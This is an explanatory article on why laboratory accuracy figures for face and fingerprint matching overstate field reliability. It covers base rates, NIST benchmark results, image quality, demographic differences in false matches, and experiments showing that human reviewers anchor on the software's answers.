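# Why Laboratory Accuracy Overstates Field Reliability When People Act on Automated Matches

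## What an automated match is and how its accuracy is measured

Automated matching systems compare the face or fingerprint of an unknown person with stored samples from known people. People use them to unlock phones, border agencies use them to check passports, and police forces and shops use them to identify strangers. In laboratory tests the best systems make very few errors, yet police have jailed people and shop staff have thrown customers out because of wrong matches. This can happen because a laboratory test measures only the software, on images whose right answers the testers already have, while an arrest also depends on people who choose the image, judge the result and decide what to do about it. Field reliability is how often the resulting action is right under the conditions of real use.

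### From camera image to arrest

Suppose a ceiling camera in a shop films a thief. A detective picks a frame that shows the face and submits it to a face search system. That frame is the probe, which is the image (or, in other searches, the fingerprint) of the unknown person. Errors can arise even at this stage. In *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a guide for the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), Clare Garvie notes that no minimum standard of photo quality applies across the United States. Many systems also let the user edit the picture before the search. Investigators have even pasted another person's eyes over a subject's closed ones.

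The detective may also choose the gallery, the stored images of known people that the software compares with the probe. It might hold booking photos, driver's license photos or pictures from the internet. If the thief is not in the gallery, every face the software returns is wrong. A larger gallery is more likely to include the thief, but it also includes more strangers who resemble the thief.

The software turns the probe into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and compares it with the templates of the gallery images. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two samples are. According to SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, the patterns behind the score do not correspond one-to-one to eyes, nose or mouth. Someone looking at the two photographs therefore cannot retrace how the software arrived at the score.

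In an investigation, the system usually returns a candidate list, which is a ranked list of the highest-scoring gallery entries, often with no minimum score. An innocent person in the gallery who scores high against the probe is a look-alike. A reviewer, the person who accepts or rejects a match, compares the probe with the candidates and picks one or none. In *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) lists factors that can affect this step, including the screen display, the time allowed, training, aptitude and fatigue.

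The investigating officer receives the name of the candidate the reviewer chose. Most US agencies treat the name as a lead that needs more work before an arrest, according to the NACDL guide. The further checks may or may not supply independent confirmation, which is evidence for or against the match that does not depend on how alike the two samples look. Phone records that place the candidate in another city would count, but not a second officer's opinion of the same two photographs. The action that follows may be an arrest, a search or a ban from the shop.

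### Comparing two samples, searching a gallery, scanning a crowd

The simplest task is to compare two samples and decide whether they come from the same person. A border gate, for example, compares a live picture of a traveler with the passport photo. The system scores how similar the two are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Grother stresses that the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

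Searching a gallery repeats the comparison across many people, so there are many more chances of a false match. A search therefore needs a higher threshold than a single comparison to give the same protection against false positives (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*). A police search of stored images has two settings: how many top candidates to return and the minimum score a candidate must reach (the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory, NPL, 2025). When a threshold is set, the correct result for a person who is not in the gallery is an empty list.

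Scanning a crowd is also a gallery search, but it runs continuously, and each face that passes the camera becomes a new probe without anyone selecting it. The gallery is a watchlist of people the police or the shop want to find, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, a glossary from the professional body for police in England and Wales, distinguishes a "true alert", in which the face on camera and the face on the watchlist are the same, from a "confirmed true alert", which officers can establish only after engaging with the person.

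Watchlist searches and searches from crime-scene photographs call for opposite thresholds. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) set a high threshold for a watchlist, because most people who pass by are not on it and staff have little time to review alerts. They set the threshold at zero for a crime-scene photograph, on the assumption that a human will always review the candidates. A buyer can learn little about accuracy on one task from a figure measured on the other.

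### The error rates

Testers call a pair of samples mated if both come from the same person, and non-mated if they come from two different people. For single comparisons, the false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that score above the threshold. For searches, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one match above the threshold. A search that returns several wrong people counts only once.

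For systems that search by making one comparison per gallery entry, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the link between the two. If FMR is the false match rate and N the number of people in the gallery, then

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as the result is small. Take a false match rate of one in a million. In a gallery of 1,000 people, about one search in 1,000 for an absent person produces a false match. With 10,000 people it is one in 100. With a million people the shortcut no longer works, and the full formula gives 63 percent.

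The formula does not fit a significant minority of search algorithms, some of which adjust their scores so that gallery size has no effect. The false match rate is also an average over people whose rates differ. According to NIST, the number of false positives in any demographic group depends on how many of its members are in the gallery, how often they falsely match one another and members of other groups, and how often users search for them.

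A search set to return a fixed number of candidates returns somebody for every probe, so the software's false positive identification rate is 100 percent, however good the algorithm is. All protection against a false match then has to come from the reviewer and later checks.

Among searches for people who are in the gallery, the hit rate is the share that return the right person. That may mean ranking the person first, placing them anywhere in the top 50, or scoring them above a threshold. Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses, because readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. For example, a fall in the hit rate from 98.5 to 97 percent doubles the misses, from 1.5 to 3 percent. The same terms apply to fingerprint searches. NIST tests these with mated searches, where the person is in the gallery, and non-mated searches, where the person is not, and requests a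 list of 100 candidates.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

An officer who receives an alert needs to know the chance that it is right, which none of these rates gives. The positive predictive value is the share of reported matches that are right. It depends on the hit rate, the false positive identification rate, and the base rate, which is how often the person sought is present, regardless of what the system reports.

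Bayes' rule combines them. In words: take the share of all searches that end in a right match, and divide it by the share that end in any match, right or wrong. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false positive identification rate,

positive predictive value = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, are on the watchlist. A system with a 90 percent hit rate correctly flags 90 of them. If it also raises a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 of the other 999,900 people, it produces about 1,000 false alerts. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts, or about 8 percent, are then correct.

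| False alarms among people not on the watchlist | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the system in the top row as 99.9 percent accurate on innocent passers-by, but an officer who stopped everyone it flagged would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. As a rule of thumb, most alerts are right only when the false alarm rate is lower than the share of wanted people among those scanned.

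The table keeps the hit rate fixed, which makes the bottom row look better than it should. An owner who raises the threshold to get fewer false alarms will also miss more people. If reaching a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 lowered the hit rate to 60 percent, 86 percent of alerts would still be right, but the system would miss 40 of the 100 wanted people.

The base rate can change while the software stays the same. If the system from the top row were used at a door where 1 visitor in 100 is on the watchlist, 90 percent of its alerts would be right. A trial in which volunteers on the watchlist make up a large part of the crowd can therefore greatly overstate how often alerts will be right on an ordinary street.

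In a search of stored images, the base rate is the chance that the offender is in the gallery. Suppose the offender is there in half of all searches and, when present, ranks first 90% of the time. The top-ranked face will then be the offender's in 45 out of 100 searches and an innocent person's in the other 55.

### Why a score of 93 percent is not a 93 percent chance

Some systems show the similarity score as a percentage, but a score of "93 percent" does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that the two images show the same person. Developers choose their own scales. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using four algorithms. Two recent ones gave scores of 6803.72 and 0.4118, both strong matches. Two from 2014 gave 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. Rescaling any of these scores to run from 0 to 100 would not make it a probability.

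Even with a better scale, the score alone could not give the chance that a match is right, because the score comes from a comparison of images and that chance also depends on the base rate. Suppose tests show that a score of 93 is 1,000 times as common among mated pairs as among non-mated pairs, which makes it strong evidence that two images show the same person. If other facts in the case had already put the chance of that at 50 percent, a score of 93 raises it to 99.9 percent. If the candidate was one of 10,000 people who were all equally likely beforehand, the same score raises it to only about 9 percent.

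The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) warns that the confidence level a system returns may differ from the true probability that the match is right. In its guidance, the US Department of Justice tells agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of showing reviewers the scores.

### Why field reliability falls short

Three causes recur in cases where people acted on wrong matches: base rates, the influence of the machine's answer on the person checking it, and confirmation steps that are missing or not independent. A simpler cause is that images from the field are worse than images in tests.

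Low base rates can make most alerts false before anyone reviews them, but a careful reviewer can remove some of the false ones. In the street example, the system produced 90 right alerts and 1,000 false ones. A reviewer who kept every right alert and rejected four out of five false ones would raise the share of right alerts from 8 to 31 percent. Rejecting only one in five false alerts would raise it to just 10 percent. Two habits of mind push reviewers toward the poorer result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first answer seen influence later judgment, so a reviewer who starts from a proposed match may look for similarities and explain away differences. The task is hard even without these biases, because the software has already filtered out the people who look obviously different.

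Confirmation can do much more than review, provided that it is independent. The better reviewer left 90 right alerts and 200 false ones. Suppose these go through a further check, such as looking for evidence that the candidate was at the scene, which a wanted person passes nine times in ten and an innocent person only once in a hundred. That leaves 81 right matches and 2 false ones, so nearly 98 percent are right. But if the check is another look at the two faces, the one-in-a-hundred figure no longer applies. The 200 innocent people are still under suspicion because they look like someone on the watchlist, and the same resemblance is likely to fool a second observer. A stricter threshold does not solve this problem. Edakoth and colleagues found that it leaves fewer false matches, but that people are worse at spotting the ones that remain.

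Face recognition works within limits of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution that Grother calls the "capture envelope". A passport office can keep its pictures inside those limits, but pictures from a ceiling camera often fall outside them. Blur and shadow lower the score of the right person, so a bad picture often produces no match. But it can also produce a false one. Grother shows false match rates rising as a head turns away from the camera, and a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a different person. On a candidate list with no threshold, a low score for the right person is also dangerous, because it can leave a look-alike in first place.

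## The NIST face search benchmark and what it leaves out

Developers of face search software advertise their results from the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, a benchmark that NIST runs. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST uses each one to search its own collections of photographs. NIST has identity records for the photographs, so it can count misses and false matches over very large numbers of searches.

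### How NIST runs the searches

The photographs come from police bookings, visa applications and border crossings, and their quality varies widely. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a commentary by one of the companies NIST has tested, describes them. The mugshots are mostly frontal portraits taken in a controlled setting. The webcam photos come from an inexpensive camera on a movable mount and are only 240 by 240 pixels. At immigration kiosks, the camera sits above a touchscreen and takes the picture without checking the traveler's pose. Most travelers are looking down at the screen, and the frame sometimes cuts off tall people's faces just above the eyes.

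Most of the searches use a gallery of 1.6 million photographs, and the largest gallery has 12 million. NIST runs each set of searches in two ways. In the first, it sets a score threshold that limits the false positive identification rate to 0.3 percent, meaning that no more than 3 in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery return anyone. If someone is in the gallery but their photograph scores below the threshold, NIST counts a miss. This method represents uses such as access control, where the software makes most decisions alone.

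NIST's second way of scoring searches represents police investigations. The algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates with no threshold, and NIST counts a miss whenever the right person does not rank first. This miss rate covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. An algorithm can therefore score almost perfectly in the investigation tables and still rank an innocent person first in every search for someone who isn't in the gallery.

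NIST (2021) also removed some images that did not belong in its mugshot test, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Every algorithm's miss rate fell. The removal was reasonable, because a face on a T-shirt is not a fair test of whether software can find the person wearing it. But the published rates come from searches with pictures that somebody has already checked.

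### The best results

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a developer based in France, announced in August 2026 that its algorithm ranked first in most of the latest tests. These included all the mugshot searches, up to the gallery of 12 million, and the searches that compare visa photos with border photos. The company did not announce its error rates, but it said that its errors in the visa and border test had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

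A first-place ranking or a 40 percent improvement can make very little difference in practice, because the leading algorithms already made few errors on good photographs. The table gives the lowest miss rates in NIST's March 2023 results, as Neurotechnology reported them. The rates in different rows may come from different algorithms.

| Photos compared | Gallery | Misses with a threshold | Misses without a threshold |
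|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Visa and border photos | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Mugshots and webcam photos | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Border photos at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Visa and kiosk photos | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Mugshots and profile views | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

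If a company started from the 0.16 percent miss rate in the visa and border row, a 40 percent cut would prevent about 6 misses per 10,000 searches. The type of photograph matters much more. Without a threshold, the best algorithm missed about 1 person in 1,250 when comparing mugshots, but 1 in 26 when comparing visa photos with kiosk photos.

A good rank on one kind of photo also doesn't reliably predict a good rank on another. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.26 percent of people in the smaller mugshot gallery with a threshold applied. With kiosk photos it missed 24 percent, about five times as many as the best competitor.

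NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. These searches count as successes in the investigation tables, although a reviewer must still decide whether the top-ranked face is the right person.

### What a gallery of 49 million does to the error rate

The gallery behind one police search in Michigan was about four times as large as the biggest in the benchmark. It held roughly 49 million images, including current and expired driver's license photos and arrest photos, according to Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*. Suppose that software compares one probe with every image in such a gallery and has a false match rate of one in a million. Then

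expected false matches = 49,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 49

The detective would get about 49 look-alikes, whether or not the thief was in the gallery.

This multiplication assumes that one in a million is the right average rate for this particular probe and gallery. It gives the expected number of false matches, so the comparisons do not have to be independent. The formula for the false positive identification rate does require independence, because it gives the chance of at least one false match.

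The average rate depends on which pairs the testers used. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarizes its results by age, sex and region of birth, bases its false match rates on pairs of people who share all three. Such people resemble each other more than two random strangers do, and most people in a statewide gallery differ from the thief in at least one of the three. If only 5 percent of the images show people who share all three with the thief, and everyone else matches falsely at a tenth of the rate, the expected number of false matches falls from 49 to about 7.

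The multiplication also counts images rather than people, so 49 false matches could involve fewer than 49 people. For example, a driver's current and expired license photos may both match. Like the formula, the multiplication does not work for algorithms that adjust their scores or that search an index and skip most of the gallery.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the system's owner has kept a threshold suited to comparing two photographs. NIST's threshold tests use a much stricter one. By the same multiplication, holding the false positive identification rate to 0.3 percent would require a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion for a gallery of 12 million images and about 1 in 16 billion for 49 million. The best algorithm of 2023 met the 0.3 percent target with 12 million mugshots and missed 0.12 percent of the people it should have found, hardly more than in the smaller gallery.

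A search of a large gallery can therefore avoid returning dozens of look-alikes if the photographs are good and the threshold is high enough, but it will return them if an agency sets the threshold too low or uses none. In the Michigan search, two algorithms each returned 243 candidates.

Small galleries can also produce frequent false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides on how to read its tables, gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, 1 visitor in 2,000 sets off a false alarm, which makes five false alarms a day if the casino has 10,000 daily visitors. If one real cheat came in each day, at most one alert in six would be right. NIST suggests that staff could take more photographs, compare the faces themselves, and look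 at the visitor's car and companions, though only the car and companions could provide independent confirmation.

### When the culprit is not in the gallery

A detective cannot know in advance whether an unidentified thief is in the gallery. If half of all culprits are there and the right one ranks first in 90 percent of those searches, 55 of every 100 top candidates are innocent, as in the earlier example. In 50 of those 55 errors the culprit was not in the gallery, and in only 5 did the software rank the culprit too low. Even software that ranked every culprit in the gallery first would remove only those 5 errors and be right in just 50 of the 100 searches.

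The next table repeats the calculation for other galleries and hit rates. The first column of results uses the hit rate that the best 2023 algorithm achieved on the 12 million mugshots.

| Culprits who are in the gallery | Right one ranks first in 99.9% of searches | 90% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 12% |

The share of culprits who appear in the gallery depends on the crime and on whose photos the gallery holds. A gallery of arrest photos will not contain a first-time offender, and a gallery of one state's driver's license photos will usually not contain a thief from another state.

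A threshold changes the result substantially. Suppose a system runs 1,000 searches and half of the culprits are in the gallery. If 90 percent of those culprits score above the threshold, the system returns the culprit in 450 searches. With a false positive identification rate of 0.3 percent, it also returns an innocent person in one or two of the 500 searches for absent culprits. If we ignore look-alikes returned alongside a real culprit, more than 99 percent of the searches that return anyone return the right person.

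However, poor photographs often score below a strict threshold. If the pictures were so bad that only 10 percent of the culprits in the gallery scored above it, the system would find 50 and miss 450. Investigators who want a lead therefore have a reason to ask for a candidate list instead, but they then lose the protection of the threshold. NIST states that a human investigation is then needed to "exonerate" the candidates, and that it can include evidence other than the photographs.

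### What blur and low resolution do to a search

Surveillance pictures are often worse than any in the benchmark. Guidance from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, gives 64 to 128 pixels between the centers of the eyes as the best range for face recognition. Merino and colleagues note that, according to the guidance, 64 pixels may be enough only in ideal conditions. A shop's camera may capture far fewer pixels between the eyes of a person at the other end of the room.

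In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured the effect of poor image quality using artificial faces, which let them degrade one property of an image at a time. They generated 50,000 faces with the image generator StyleGAN3 and selected 167 for a gallery, aiming for roughly the same mix of sex and race as the US population. They then searched the gallery for 167 faces, 83 that were in it and 84 that were not.

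The team altered the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution of the probes. They lowered the resolution by shrinking a picture to as little as 1 percent of its original scale and enlarging it again, which left it blocky. They searched with ArcFace, an open-source face recognition model, at the threshold its developers recommend, and ran the simulation 256 times.

Misses increased as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution and less with changes in brightness and contrast. False positives were generally most common when the pictures were close to their original quality and became rarer as the quality fell, although low contrast or too much brightness could also produce many of them. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

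The likely reason is that damage to a picture lowers its similarity scores against everyone, including strangers, so fewer strangers score above the threshold. This protects innocent people only when the search uses a threshold.

Not all algorithms behave like this one. Merino and colleagues cite earlier research in which severe blur or very low resolution could raise the false positive identification rate. To find out which pattern applies, an agency would need to test its own software on the kind of pictures it uses.

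The experiment also made the task easier than a real search in some ways and harder in others. The gallery was almost 300,000 times smaller than the one in Michigan. When a person was in the gallery, the probe was an altered copy of the gallery picture, so the face had not aged and the camera was the same. The experiment also tested each defect separately, while a frame from a ceiling camera may be dark, blurred and taken from above at once. But the team forced the software to process pictures in which it could not detect a face, which a working system might reject. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which defects matter than about how often a police search will fail.

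### Differences between groups that an average hides

Cuellar and colleagues found that false positive rates tended to be highest for Black women and were often lowest for white men. As image quality fell, this gap narrowed, but the gap in false negative rates widened. Asian and Black women generally had the highest false negative rates.

NIST measured such differences on a much larger scale with real photographs. It used about 858,000 good pictures from visa-type applications to search a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. The people were born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe, and NIST used region of birth to approximate ethnicity. For each algorithm, it set the threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match.

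With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, or roughly two searches in five. For West African women, it was 19 times higher. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. A buyer who picked the second algorithm would avoid most of this disparity.

Part of the 200-fold difference came from the gallery, which contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances of a false match. The difference is still about 60-fold after dividing by the number of women in each group.

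False match rates also differ widely between demographic groups when an algorithm compares just two photographs, where gallery size plays no part. One algorithm that NIST examined falsely matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 once in 72.

NIST explains that false matches arise mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even in pristine images, so better cameras would not eliminate them. False match rates can differ between groups if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Misses depend much more on photography. For example, a dark-skinned person may be underexposed in poor light, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph a very tall person at a bad angle.

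An overall error rate can hide all of this. In a simplified example from NIST's slides, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and nobody matches a person of the other sex. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, they can expect about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, even though the gallery contains four times as many men. The overall rate is about 10 false matches per 100 searches, but the rate is about 20 for women and 0.8 for men.

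### How far the developers' reply holds

NIST finds much larger differences between groups in false matches than in misses. A miss may let a culprit go free, but a wrongful arrest starts with a false match. Developers and their allies answer that the best algorithms are accurate for everyone. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, points to 17 of the top algorithms in NIST's tests of single comparisons, which missed no more than 0.49 percent of Black women and 0.85 percent of white men. These rates are low and similar, but they cover only misses.

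The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* addresses false matches by citing an algorithm whose false match rate for Black women was 10 times the rate for white men but still only 1 in 1,000. That may be a fair defense for unlocking a phone, but in a search the rate applies to every comparison. Searching a gallery of 10,000 Black women for a Black woman who is not in it would produce about 10 false matches, while searching a gallery of 10,000 white men for an absent white man would produce about one. The association adds that companies are less likely to sell the weaker algorithms NIST tests, which is plausible but doesn't help a buyer judge a particular product.

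Despite their findings on poor images, Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They compare its false positive rate of 0.0001 percent with 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison. The face recognition figure comes from a NIST test of single comparisons with good photographs. At that rate, one in a million, a search of a gallery of 49 million would yield 49 look-alikes. The comparison with fingerprints therefore cannot settle how reliable a police face search is.

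In response to critics who call its test images too ideal, NIST accepts that it does not have pictures with every possible defect and that poor pictures cause more misses. But it points out that its good pictures were enough to reveal the large differences in false matches, so critics are wrong to assume that only bad pictures would expose them. This is a sound defense of the benchmark as a way to detect faulty algorithms, but it does not show that the low miss rates for mugshots would hold for surveillance video.

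The developers' case is strongest when the photographs are good and the system's owner has tested the threshold on the population it will search. But the threshold often comes from the supplier, who may have calibrated it on a different population. NIST advises agencies to arrange outside tests before they start, to test the working system as well, and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. That would protect the people most at risk of a false match but cause more misses overall.

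For a NIST result to apply, the agency must also run software as good as the version NIST tested. Companies send NIST prototypes, and an agency may keep an old version for years. Merino and colleagues report that one of the two algorithms in the Michigan search dated from about 2018 and the other from 2011. Neither had a threshold to keep look-alikes off its list of 243 faces, so the analyst who reviewed the faces had to rule them out.

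## Experiments on people who check a face match

In a search without a threshold, like the one in Michigan, the reviewer is the first person who can stop a look-alike from becoming a suspect. In psychology experiments, people who judge one pair of faces at a time reject most false matches, but also many true ones. They do much worse with a list of look-alikes, and seeing the machine's answer first makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

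### Passport staff and candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, ran the first published test with candidate lists like those in daily use. Australia's passport office checked whether applicants already held a passport under another name. Its software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the test lists, the team replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

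In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit got 45 percent of the lists right when the applicant was an adult and 39 percent when the applicant was a child. The team then allowed 18 seconds per list and tested 24 passport officers, seven specialist examiners, and 48 students and members of the public. The officers got 48.1 percent right, the untrained group 47.6 percent and the examiners 69.1 percent. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, but staff with more years of service did no better. Individual passport staff scored from 20 to 85 percent.

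Because half of the lists did not contain the applicant, someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the officers. Passport officers also struggled with the simpler task of comparing a photograph with a person standing in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), they accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

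White and colleagues concluded from the candidate-list results that an agency should halve its software's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the whole system. That rule is too simple because the result depends on how many lists contain the right person, and in passport work very few do. Their explanation of why the task is difficult is more useful. In an older experiment, people made about 30 percent errors with lineups of ten faces, even though the photographs were taken only minutes apart. The passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes the right person harder to recognize, but that gap cannot explain the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant. For those errors, the team suggested that software searching a million faces finds closer look-alikes than a researcher can find in a small collection.

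### Inability, anchoring and rare errors

A reviewer may accept a false match for several reasons. The two faces may look the same to the reviewer, who would have made the same mistake without any software. The reviewer may have doubts but accept the software's answer anyway, an effect called anchoring. Or the reviewer may have seen so many correct matches that the next one seems certain to be correct. These causes need different remedies, because training in face comparison will not help much if reviewers defer to the software, and hiding its answer will not help reviewers who cannot tell the faces apart.

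Researchers separate ability from leaning with signal detection theory, which uses two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells mated pairs from non-mated ones. The criterion measures how much similarity the person demands before answering "same". If H is the share of mated pairs a person accepts and F the share of non-mated pairs the person accepts, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

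where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means guessing. A criterion above zero means a leaning toward "different", and one below zero a leaning toward "same". Poor ability appears as low sensitivity. Anchoring on a proposed match lowers the criterion, and so does a long run of true matches, so telling those two apart takes a suitable experiment.

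### What a prior answer does to judgment

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them two photos of the same person. They also included two easy pairs of celebrities and dropped the 33 volunteers who got these wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or of another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no information about whether the faces matched.

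| Label on the pair | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label changed the volunteers' criterion, while the small differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. This suggests that the volunteers looked at the faces as carefully as before but needed less similarity to agree with "same person". As a result, the chance that they would accept an innocent look-alike rose from 17 to 25 percent.

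The volunteers followed labels from a person as much as labels from a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's judgment than distrusted a computer's. So a second officer who knows the first officer's decision is open to the same influence as a reviewer who knows the software's result.

Automated match results still influence people who are told to ignore them. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students pairs of faces with labels like those on the screens of staff who supervise automatic passport gates. Sixty percent of the labels were right, 20 percent were wrong and the rest read "unresolved". Thirty students told to disregard the labels correctly rejected 69 percent of pairs showing different people when the label was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Another 30, told to check each pair carefully because some labels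 were wrong, rejected 70 percent and 48 percent. Checking carefully drew their attention to the labels, and they did worse on wrongly labelled pairs than the students who tried to ignore the labels.

An algorithm's answer may influence people more when the pictures are poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people moved further toward a fictional algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. The experiment did not test blurred surveillance pictures, but these also hide much of a face and could have a similar effect.

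### Teams that did worse than the software alone

A real system is right far more often than Howard's labels were, so following it usually helps. An agency needs to know whether a person and a good system together do better than the system alone.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 American adults each judge 40 pairs of faces alone and then 40 more while seeing a system's decisions. The researchers took these decisions from a real algorithm, added errors so that the system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, and told participants that it was 95 percent accurate. Earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock used a harder set of faces and a system that was 97.6 percent accurate.

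In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants first judged whether each pair matched, then saw the automated system's decision and gave a final answer.

| Experiment | People alone | People who saw the system's answer | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, earlier experiments | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
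| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In every experiment, people were more accurate with the system's help than without it, but less accurate than the system alone. They overruled some of its right answers and failed to correct many of its wrong ones. They could have matched its accuracy by accepting every answer, but their review would then have served no purpose.

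Carragher and colleagues also compared answers to the same difficult pairs with and without the system's wrong decision. People judged about 78 percent of the pairs correctly when they saw only the faces. When they also saw the wrong decision, participants who trusted the system got 53 percent right and those who distrusted it got 67 percent right. But those who trusted the system gained more from it overall, because it was usually right. An agency that tells its reviewers to trust the software less would therefore lose some of that benefit.

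Some people combined their own judgment with the system's answers successfully. Of the 160 participants, 74 matched or beat the system's 95 percent accuracy, and 15 made no errors. They tended to be good at matching faces before they had any help. However, the faces were easier than the experimenters had intended, and a perfect score required correcting only two errors by the system.

Time pressure made people rely on the system more in an experiment by Hua and colleagues. Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8 percent of pairs they saw for ten. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44 percent on the two-second pairs and by 31 percent on the ten-second pairs. That difference in accuracy could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

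Participants' doubt about their first answer affected switching more than time did. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of pairs when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. People who had been certain switched on about 7 percent either way. Many participants abandoned a right answer even though they had recorded their own judgment before seeing the system's, which is a common suggestion for reducing anchoring. They could not look at the faces again, though, which a reviewer in an office can usually do.

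These results do not justify removing the reviewer. Overall accuracy counts missed and false matches equally, but only a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. If the reviewer sees only the matches the software has reported and can only reject them, review cannot add false matches, though it will also reject some true ones. If the software instead returns a list of candidates, without a threshold to determine which faces count as matches, the reviewer can turn an innocent person into a suspect by picking the wrong face.

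### Case details and scores beside a face

Police facial recognition software can show a similarity score next to each candidate, along with details such as a criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested both kinds of information on 149 members of the public. In each of two cases, participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates. The robbers' pictures came from real investigations, and the candidates were similar-looking people from the internet, so any candidate a participant picked was presumably the wrong person.

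In one case the experimenters randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. Participants rated the face with the top score most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores made no difference when participants chose a culprit, and each candidate received about a third of the picks.

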